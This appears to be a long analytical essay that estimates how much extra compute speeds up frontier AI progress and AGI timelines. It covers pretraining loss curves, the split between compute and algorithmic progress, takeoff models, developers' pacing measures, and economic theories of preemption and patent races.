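After that, compute per run would grow about 3.3-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. To keep the old pace, they would have to raise cluster spending about fourfold a year instead of threefold. Spending will therefore affect the size of the largest runs more in the late 2020s than before. But if methods improve faster than threefold a year, the best length for a training run is shorter, and at sixfold a year it is under six months.

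### The largest runs in 2026

Epoch AI's trend analysis stops in May 2024, when the largest training run it knew of was Gemini Ultra's. If compute grew four- or fivefold a year from that run, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use between about 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 operations. The first model that Epoch estimated at more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

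On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that were the most capable available, used less than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less. Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later co-founded Anthropic, made the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining.

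For comparison, 10^26 is only five times Epoch's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, a model from March 2023. Fourfold growth each year since then would have brought training compute to about 160 times that estimate.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, pointed out in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting the statement. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26, and Nesov guesses that the model whose pretraining Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will use about 1.5 × 10^27. Both figures are informed guesses, but even the larger one is below Epoch's trend.

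A run of 10^26 operations also costs little compared with the capital commitments. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that rate in practice, the run needs about 70 million chip-hours, or about $175 million at $2.50 an hour. Anthropic had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to complete the run in about three days. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, enough for more than fifty such runs. So if the commitments speed up capability research, most of the speedup does not come from letting a developer afford one more run of this size.

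### What the loss curves show

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. The paper included OpenAI's own numbers for 13 models, tested on held-out code from the company's codebase. Two weeks later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's curve.

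机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese) gives the fullest account of both sets of numbers. It lists each model's score on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests into one number.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
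| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because the companies measure loss on different data and in different units. The AECI scores aren't perfectly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

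OpenAI's loss barely moved for years. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years later, scored much the same. OpenAI's data center capacity grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and almost none of that appears as lower pretraining loss. Its models became far more capable in the meantime, mainly through RL and other work after pretraining. (GPT-4.5, the main exception, was a larger model with a clearly lower loss, and it still scored below o3.)

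Some of the flatness could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens carry more text, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some real improvement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole graph's shape might be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

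In 2026 the loss began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's numbers. The line falls 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. METR's full range for the speedup is four to ten times, and measures of capability didn't speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

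OpenAI's enormous spending could explain this fall, but gw (2026) offers another explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. By then it had a lot of installed compute that its pretraining hadn't been using, so it could scale up several times in a few months. On this account, the jump required the chips, but its timing depended on the research.

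We can't tell from the loss numbers alone how much compute contributed. In the scaling formula, the extra effective compute behind a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 depends heavily on the floor, E, which OpenAI hasn't published. With b at 0.15, a floor of 0.3 implies about 6.5 times as much effective compute, and a floor of 0.6 implies about 80 times. Raschka wrote that he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would show how much of each fall came from larger runs.

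### Compute and methods

According to 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been so fast in the last few years that it has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

This is quite different from Epoch AI's view in 2024, when it attributed about two thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to greater scale and called compute the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Both views could be right for their own periods. From 2020 to 2023 developers mainly made pretraining larger, whereas much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning and better data.

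Estimates of algorithmic progress vary by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI assumed in its work on run length that methods become three times as efficient each year, with a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the results of many tests on a common scale and estimated an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year.

If training compute grows 4.6-fold a year and methods improve threefold, compute accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute. If methods improve sixfold, it accounts for 46%. Higher spending accounted for about 60–80% of the growth in training compute, depending on how one treats longer runs. Multiplied together, these shares imply that spending on larger training runs explains 28–46% of the growth in effective compute. The share is probably lower for Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which used less compute than the trend predicts.

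Another way to compare them is to estimate the cost of matching a 2026 model with the methods of March 2023. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, a developer using the old ones would need about 56 times as much compute. At sixfold a year, it would need about 700 times as much. For a model that used 10^26 operations, the cost would rise from $175 million to between $10 billion and $125 billion. A developer with 2026 methods but only GPT-4's compute would need five times as much compute to match the same model. The calculation is rough, and there may not be enough good text for runs as large as the old methods would require. But it suggests that losing three and a half years of research would have hurt a developer much more than keeping its runs at their 2023 size.

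### Methods that work only at large scale

The analysis so far treats compute and methods as separate, but they may not be. Some methods improve efficiency much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. In his invented example, it makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. Someone who measured only the large run would credit the method with the whole gain, even though most of it appeared because the developer had bought more chips.

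How much this matters depends on how long developers wait between measurements. Davidson imagines a company that trains its best model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations. The obvious estimate of how much methods improved is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3-fold. But suppose the company also tries the new methods at the 2025 scale and finds them worth only a 2.5-fold increase in compute.

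In this example, effective compute rose tenfold. The new chips alone would have raised it by a factor of 3 and the new methods alone by a factor of 2.5, for a combined factor of 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.33, about an eighth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, arose only because the company had both, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

Davidson guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small. That short-run measure suits his question, which is whether AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips. Assessing the effect of a developer's spending over five or six years requires the long-run comparison, in which compute may have grown a thousandfold and the distortion could be much larger.

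The best direct test in the public literature is small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of the best public training recipe and the best public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They used up to 10^19 operations per model and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

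This is much slower than the threefold or sixfold estimates for large models. Scale-dependent methods could explain part of the gap, but so could companies' secret methods and Patel and Han's omission of RL. They also think their result understates the value of newer recipes. Large training runs tend to break because the calculations become unstable or the machines run out of memory, and much research on model design has gone into preventing this. On that view, better methods and more compute are complements, and a developer with few chips would gain little from many of the best ideas.

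Data improvements might work the other way around. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, since large ones have the capacity to learn from messy text. So scale-dependence doesn't always favor the developer with the most compute.

### Experiments use compute too

Even if methods drove most of the recent gains, developers needed chips to find those methods. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do RL. The small size of Anthropic's final training runs therefore doesn't show that its spending was wasted or went mainly to serving customers. By Downing's estimate, most of its compute went to research and development.

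Money can improve training methods by paying for experiments. To test an idea, such as leaving certain web pages out of the training text, a researcher trains one model with the change and one without, and compares them. Most ideas fail, so the company runs many pairs. If each test run is a hundredth of the scale of a final run of 10^26 operations, fifty pairs use as many operations as the final run. If a method helps only at large scale, small tests will miss it, and the company has to pay for bigger ones. A rival with a tenth of the compute could have the same idea and wrongly discard it.

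This could make the estimate of 28–46% much too low, since it leaves out what spending contributes to better methods. Still, it seems too strong to attribute nearly all the growth in effective compute to money, as we could if compute for experiments were the only limit on algorithmic progress. Researchers' time and judgment are also scarce, and a sensible company tries its most promising ideas first, so doubling the number of experiments shouldn't double the rate of discovery. If gw is right, OpenAI took about two years to get its pretraining working again, even though it had plenty of compute in 2024 and 2025.

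Some algorithmic progress also doesn't depend on any one developer. All the recipes and data in Patel and Han's test were public, so a company that spent much less could have used them too. A developer that cuts its budget loses the methods it would have found itself, but it can still use what others publish. Its progress therefore depends less on its own spending than the industry's progress depends on the industry's total spending.

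Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. Regular figures from several companies would show whether those that run more experiments find better methods.

### From correlation to cause

Compute and capability have risen together for fifteen years, but any two things that grow steadily will be correlated, even if neither causes the other. The number of AI researchers also rose over that period. Capability also causes spending, since in OpenAI's flywheel better models bring in the revenue that pays for more chips. Spending would therefore rise with capability even if the extra chips improved the models very little.

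Scaling-law experiments avoid this problem. Researchers choose the amount of compute, hold the method fixed and measure how far the loss falls, so the loss can't have caused the compute. The results are strong evidence that a developer with more compute can pretrain a better model at a given moment. They are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because developers constantly changed their methods and often spent their compute on things other than pretraining.

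If spending set the pace of AI progress, capability should have sped up when compute growth did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. This timing suggests that a new method caused the acceleration, but Epoch's growth rates for training compute end in May 2024, so we can't tell from them whether compute growth sped up too.

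The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) breaks the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Others have attributed Anthropic's doubling to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist thinks it looks more like Anthropic scaling up RL a year or so after OpenAI. If general growth in spending were responsible, it would be odd for two companies that were both expanding quickly to speed up at such different times.

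Money could still play an important role, because large-scale RL needs a lot of compute and Anthropic may have started later partly because it had fewer chips. Spending can also take years to affect capability. OpenAI built capacity through 2024 and 2025 while its pretraining loss stayed flat, and then the loss fell sharply within months. If OpenAI had signed for half as much compute, its 2026 models would probably have been smaller or later, even with the same research. Yet comparing spending and capability year by year would suggest that the 2024 chips did nothing for pretraining.

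## How much sooner AGI arrives if one developer has more compute

Simple models of AI progress mostly imply that a developer that doubled its compute, and kept it doubled, would reach AGI about two to six months sooner. The date when any developer first reaches AGI usually moves by less than that.

### A threshold model

Suppose a developer builds AGI as soon as its effective compute reaches some threshold, C*. It has C today, and this amount grows at a continuous rate g. The developer then reaches the threshold after T years, where

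C × e^(gT) = C*, so T = ln(C*/C) / g

If the developer suddenly has m times as much compute, and grows at the same rate from the higher level, C becomes mC and T falls by

ln(m) / g

The threshold has dropped out of the answer. This is convenient, because nobody knows how much compute AGI needs.

If compute grows fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the growth rate g is ln 5, or 1.61. Doubling compute then saves 0.69 ÷ 1.61 = 0.43 years, or about 5.2 months, the time compute would have taken to double anyway. If methods also become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and doubling compute saves only about 2.4 months.

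| Extra compute | Compute grows 5× a year | Methods also improve 3× | Methods also improve 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 22 days | 13 days | 10 days |
| Twice as much | 5.2 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| Ten times as much | 17 months | 10 months | 8 months |

So the faster AI is progressing, the less time a given multiple of compute saves. A tenfold increase would cost a developer of OpenAI's size more than $2 trillion and save less than a year and a half in every column.

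Comparing the United States with China gives a rough check on the threshold model. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Under the model, this gives the US a lead of about 8 months if methods improve sixfold a year, and 16 months if only compute matters. Amodei says the actual lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The agreement is only weak evidence for the model, because individual companies train the AI systems and Chinese developers learn from American developers.

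### How long the advantage lasts

The formula assumes that, until AGI arrives, the developer's compute stays the same multiple of what it would otherwise have been. But most contracts add a fixed amount of hardware to a total that is growing quickly, so the multiple shrinks over time.

Forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so one extra gigawatt, at about $47 billion, would increase its compute by about 18%. If OpenAI reached AGI then, the extra gigawatt would save between 18 and 38 days, depending on whether methods also improve. But if OpenAI's capacity triples each year and AGI arrives two years later, the extra gigawatt would add only 2% to its compute by then and save two to five days. To keep the 18% advantage, OpenAI would have to keep signing contracts 18% larger than it otherwise would have.

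The threshold model probably understates how much early compute helps. In the model, last year's chips matter only for the capacity they still provide, but researchers also used them to run experiments, and they still have what they learned.

### When compute also improves the methods

The 30-fold version of the model also assumes that methods improve at the same pace however many chips the developer has. That would be true for a developer that copied all its methods from others, but the leading companies find many of theirs through their own experiments.

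Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same staff and twice the research compute, methods improve about 1.37 times as fast. With this effect included, doubling compute saves about 5.9 months instead of 2.4 if AGI was two years away at 30-fold growth. If AGI was one year away, doubling saves about 4 months. The saving is larger when AGI is further away because the extra chips keep producing extra discoveries for as long as the developer has them.

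These figures are probably too high for a single developer, which would have received some of its methods from competitors anyway. The exponents are also uncertain. METR attributed about 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli uses the equation to argue that AI's share is below 50% and that research compute explains much of the speedup. That argument relies on Anthropic having a strong incentive to increase research compute as its researchers became more productive, so it isn't a direct measurement of the effect of extra chips.

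### Gan's takeoff equation

The economist Li Gan has published a model in which all progress depends on research compute. It covers the takeoff period, from when AI can automate coding for AI research to when AI surpasses human experts in every field. That endpoint is more demanding than AGI, which only requires AI to match skilled people.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures capability by an index, F, that runs from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

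dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is the developer's installed compute, and x is the share it gives to capability research. φ(F) is how productive research is when the developer can use models of capability F. Gan assumes that a given amount of compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of research.

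Gan also assumes that installed compute doubles every six months and that a developer using half of it for capability research finishes in 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the midpoint of the index and only about three more to reach the top.

To find the arrival date for a different research share, divide both sides by φ(F) and add up over the whole takeoff period. The left side becomes a fixed amount of research that any developer must complete. The right side is the accumulated square root of research compute, which doubles every year because compute itself doubles every six months. Setting the totals equal for the standard developer, with x = 0.5, and another with research share x gives

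2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where T is in months. If the developer cuts its research share from 50% to 25%, the square root is 1.41, the right side is 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. Halving research compute therefore costs about four months.

Since x and K appear only as a product, doubling installed compute has the same effect as doubling the share. Doubling the share would leave nothing for customers or safety, but a developer with twice as many chips could keep the same split. With twice the chips, the right side is 2.29 and the developer finishes in about 14.4 months, 3.6 months sooner.

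Starting with twice the usual compute can bring AGI forward by at most six months, because the standard developer's compute doubles every six months. If chips were all that mattered, as in a threshold model where methods never change, the larger developer would be exactly six months ahead. But by month six the standard developer has also done six months of research, which the larger developer still has to do. Its extra chips let it do that research in about 2.4 months, so it is about 3.6 months ahead.

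Because φ has dropped out of the formula, AI's effect on the productivity of AI research changes this result only through the length of the takeoff period. Gan took that length from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the standard developer's takeoff period were nine months instead of 18, doubling its compute would save about 2.2 months, compared with about 5.1 months if the period were three years.

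The square root is also an assumption, though it is close to the exponent of 0.45 in Tadepalli's equation. An exponent of 0.5 may be too low late in the takeoff period. As Parrack points out, more compute means more AI researchers as well as more experiments running in parallel. Once AI does most of the research, extra chips increase both of Tadepalli's inputs, and research speed might become roughly proportional to compute. If Gan's model assumes proportional speed and is otherwise unchanged, doubling compute saves about five months.

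| Model | Time saved by doubling compute |
|---|---|
| Threshold, compute grows 5× a year | 5.2 months |
| Threshold, methods also improve 6× a year | 2.4 months |
| The same, with own compute speeding up methods, AGI two years away | 5.9 months |
| Gan, square root of compute | 3.6 months |
| Gan, research speed proportional to compute | 5.0 months |

The lowest estimate is the only one in which much of the progress happens without the developer's own compute. So the estimates differ mainly in how far a developer that bought fewer chips could rely on its staff's ideas and other people's discoveries.

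Gan's figures leave out any time the developer saves before the takeoff period begins. That time can't simply be added to the figures, because a developer that starts the period earlier also starts it with fewer chips. For example, if doubling compute brings the start forward by 2.4 months, the developer begins with about 1.5 times the standard amount of compute, saves another 2.2 months during the takeoff period, and finishes about four and a half months ahead.

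### Estimates from real and proposed slowdowns

Developers have recently started to announce pacing, or deliberately advancing capabilities more slowly than they could. Estimates of the resulting delays show which uses of compute most affect when AGI arrives.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a similar wait of perhaps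 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer.

The AI Futures Project has a model of how quickly AI will automate AI research. Lifland (2026) used the group's modeling to estimate the effect of each measure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's takeoff model separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), two more members of the group, proposed a stronger measure under which companies would give at most 15% of their compute to capability research from January 2027.

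The estimates use several milestones as endpoints. One is a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research. Another is top-expert-dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work and also marks the end of Gan's takeoff period.

| Measure | Applies to | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
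| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | All frontier developers | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | All frontier developers | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
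| 60–90-day wait | All frontier developers | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute | All frontier developers | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Delaying the large run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only two or three days because its research continues. Its staff can keep testing ideas and run experiments on chips that the large run doesn't need yet, so the run uses better methods when it starts. If methods improve sixfold a year, six weeks makes a run about 23% more efficient, so the January model should be better than the November one would have been. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls these accumulated improvements an algorithmic overhang. Lifland thinks the true setback is slightly longer than the estimated two or three days, but it would have to be many times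 longer to approach six weeks.

Amodei called the delay very substantial for a race in which American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It could well affect which developer releases the best product next spring. But if one more contract only lets a developer start its next large training run six weeks earlier, Lifland's estimate suggests it would bring dangerous capabilities just days closer.

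A waiting period after each new model slows the feedback by which better models speed up research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that Anthropic trains six more generations of models before losing control of its AI, and that all progress stops for 14 days after each. The total delay would be 84 days, which Häggström considered hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay is less than half as long, because developers keep working with their best deployed model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

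Having to use an older model slows a developer more when progress is faster. If AI is doubling the speed of research every four months, a developer that must use a model 60 days old works at about 71% of the speed it could have reached. If research speed were doubling every month, the same wait would initially reduce that figure to 25%. This helps explain why Lifland finds a longer delay for top-expert-dominating AI than for the superhuman AI researcher that comes before it.

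*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) notes that a cap on research compute takes effect immediately. Of these measures, such a cap is the closest to a developer having bought fewer chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, so the cap divides its research compute by about 4.3. If the company would otherwise have finished Gan's takeoff period in 18 months, Gan's formula gives a delay of about nine months, or nearly twelve if research speed is proportional to compute. The proportional version may fit better here, because Larsen and Dean count the AI agents that do capability research as well as the experiments. Their estimate of a year is therefore close to what Gan's model implies.

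This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Gan took the 18 months from the same group. The group's model has also been seriously wrong at least once. METR's findings on Anthropic imply that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit that even their most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier had given this a probability below 4%. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

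Small changes to the model can matter more than any of the measures in the table. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) describes a version in which the only change is that AI improves more slowly at judging whether research has real value outside the tests, which delays top-expert-dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. Both versions fix compute growth in advance at about 180% a year, so they don't account for investors paying for more chips in response to faster progress.

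### Why the first developer sets the date

The estimates so far are of when a particular developer reaches a milestone. The date AGI arrives in the world is the earliest of all the developers' dates rather than their average.

One of several close competitors may make little difference to when AGI first arrives. Suppose five developers each have an equal chance of succeeding at any time between one and three years from now, independently of one another. Each takes two years on average, but the first to succeed takes one year and four months on average. Without one of the five, the first success would come only about 24 days later on average. Real developers' dates aren't independent, since they use similar methods and face similar obstacles, so the 24-day figure is only illustrative.

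How much a developer's compute changes AGI's arrival date also depends on whether that developer is ahead or behind. Suppose the leader would build AGI in 18 months and its closest rival in 20. Either could save three months by buying more compute, or lose three by buying less.

| What changes | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Effect on the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader buys more | 15 months | 20 months | 3 months sooner |
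| Leader buys less | 21 months | 20 months | 2 months later |
| Follower buys more | 18 months | 17 months | 1 month sooner |
| Follower buys less | 18 months | 23 months | None |

All the time the leader saves counts, but a cut in its spending can delay AGI only until the follower gets there. The follower's spending affects the date only if it overtakes the leader. (The table holds everyone else's plans fixed, although a rival might well change its own spending in response.)

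To estimate how much a small change in one developer's compute shifts the expected date of the first AGI, multiply the shift in that developer's own date by its probability of being first. If OpenAI had a 30% chance of being first, an extra gigawatt that got it to AGI 18 to 38 days sooner would bring the expected date forward by about 5 to 11 days. A very large purchase has a bigger effect than this rule suggests because it also makes the developer more likely to be first, while a very large cut has a smaller effect because another developer would probably get there before it.

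The leader's spending matters more if followers depend on the leader, for example by training on its models' outputs (distillation) or copying its methods. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the follower in the table above depends on the leader in this way, it might take 21 months when the leader buys less, and the leader's cut would delay AGI by the full three months. Amodei also acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

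Moving chips from one developer to another can therefore bring AGI sooner even if the total number of chips stays the same. Renting Colossus 1 from xAI gave Anthropic up to about 30% more compute than it had at the end of 2025. If Anthropic kept a 30% advantage, it would reach AGI four to eight weeks sooner under the threshold model. If Anthropic would have been first anyway, the first AGI would also arrive four to eight weeks sooner, and xAI's loss of compute wouldn't offset that.

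## How rivals should respond, in theory and in experiments

When one developer buys more compute, its rivals may respond in ways that add to the effect on AGI's arrival date or cancel it. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s. In models of preemption, a company invests so heavily that others stay out of the market. In models of patent races, rivals close behind speed up and rivals far behind give up.

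### Capacity that keeps rivals out

*Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing* (Spence, 1977) argued that existing companies can keep newcomers out by holding enough capacity to make entry unprofitable. This works partly because the companies can't undo the investment.

Suppose, for example, that the price of a service is $100 minus one dollar for every unit sold, and that each unit needs $40 of capacity and costs nothing else to produce. If two companies build at the same time, each builds 20 units, the price is $60 and each earns $400. Now suppose one company has already built 40 units. Their cost is sunk, so it will sell all 40 even at a low price. A newcomer then earns the most by building 10 units, which lowers the price to $50 and earns it $100. If entering the market also has a fixed cost of $200, the newcomer enters only in the first case.

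Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, studied how an established company's early decisions shape what a newcomer expects to happen after it enters. Spence had concluded that companies would hold idle capacity as a deterrent, but according to AUEB's lecture notes, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit found that this relied on a threat the company would have no reason to carry out. In the example, the established company would never want to sell more than about 47 units once a newcomer had arrived, so building capacity for 60 would deter no more newcomers than building for 47. This is not much of a problem for AI developers at present, because they are short of compute and would use whatever they bought.

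A later paper, *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Deneckere and Faith, 2000), found that an established company may hold idle capacity after all, and that capacity deters rivals partly because it takes time to build. In another, Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, companies can avoid some of their fixed costs by leaving the market, so a newcomer can drive out an established company by making a large enough commitment. AI developers have large avoidable costs, such as research staff, so a newcomer's huge contract might push out an older rival.

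### Patent races

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace the theory of patent races back to models such as Glenn Loury's (1979), in which each company decides once how much to invest. In a simple version, a company's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. The table shows what a developer gains by raising its effort from 1 to 1.5.

| Rival's effort | Chance of winning with effort 1 | Chance with effort 1.5 | Gain |
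|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 75% | 8 points |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 8 points |
| 10 | 9% | 13% | 4 points |

Extra effort is worth most to the developer when it and its rival are level. A rise in the rival's effort from 0.5 to 1, matching the developer's, gives the developer more reason to spend, but a further rise to 10 cuts that reason by more than half. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in the 1980s, in races where companies watch each other's progress and adjust. Companies compete hardest when they are close, and a company that falls far enough behind reduces its effort.

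When companies pay also affects how rivals respond. In Loury's model they pay the whole cost at the start, while in Tom Lee and Louis Wilde's 1980 version they pay only for as long as the race lasts. If a rival speeds up in the 1980 version, the race ends sooner and costs everyone less. Among companies of similar size, more effort by one leads the others to spend less in Loury's model and more in Lee and Wilde's. A multi-year take-or-pay contract is closer to Loury's model, and renting chips by the month is closer to Lee and Wilde's, so a rival should be more willing to respond by spending more if it can rent.

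### Whether these models fit AI

A commitment can deter rivals only if they know about it before they make their own plans. Anyone can read in Anthropic's filing how much the company has promised to pay. But rivals can't see how much of the compute will go to capability research, and they have to guess how much of an "up to" deal will be carried out.

The developer must also be unable to reverse its commitment. Take-or-pay contracts lock in the spending, but the developer can still let other companies use the chips. xAI did this when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a rival that the site might have deterred.

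Finally, the commitment must be large enough to settle who wins, or at least to make competing unprofitable. This is the most doubtful condition. Doubling compute probably saves a developer only two to six months, which is not an obvious reason for a competitor to give up. Google and Meta can fund AI from their other businesses and use the chips for other purposes if they lose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would be able to dominate the losers, even in a race between countries. If losers can catch up later, developers have less reason to race, but also less reason to drop out.

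Preemption therefore seems more likely to work against companies that haven't reached the frontier than against those already there. A startup that would need several years and tens of billions of dollars to compete is in much the same position as the newcomer in the example.

### Gan's contest

The classic models also leave out the possibility that AGI harms the winner along with everyone else. Gan adds this possibility to the takeoff model. Each of three competing developers chooses a fixed share of its compute to give to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Otherwise, each keeps a business worth B, and one also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. In the baseline, Π is three times B.

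A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies its odds of beating that rival by e^κ, where κ is 0.075. A full year multiplies them by about 2.5, so a developer that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

The benefit of going slower is that safety researchers have longer to learn before models become dangerous. Gan calls this the value of a month, meaning the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, or the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole takeoff period. A developer accepts the delay only if the value of a month is at least

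Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. π is the prize as a share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB), which equals one half in the baseline.

To see where this hurdle comes from, suppose one of the three developers considers arriving a month sooner. It would receive everything a month earlier, which is worth 0.25%. Its chance of winning would also rise by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3B, so this adds 0.05B to the developer's expected value of 2B (its business plus a one-third chance of the prize). That is a further gain of 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

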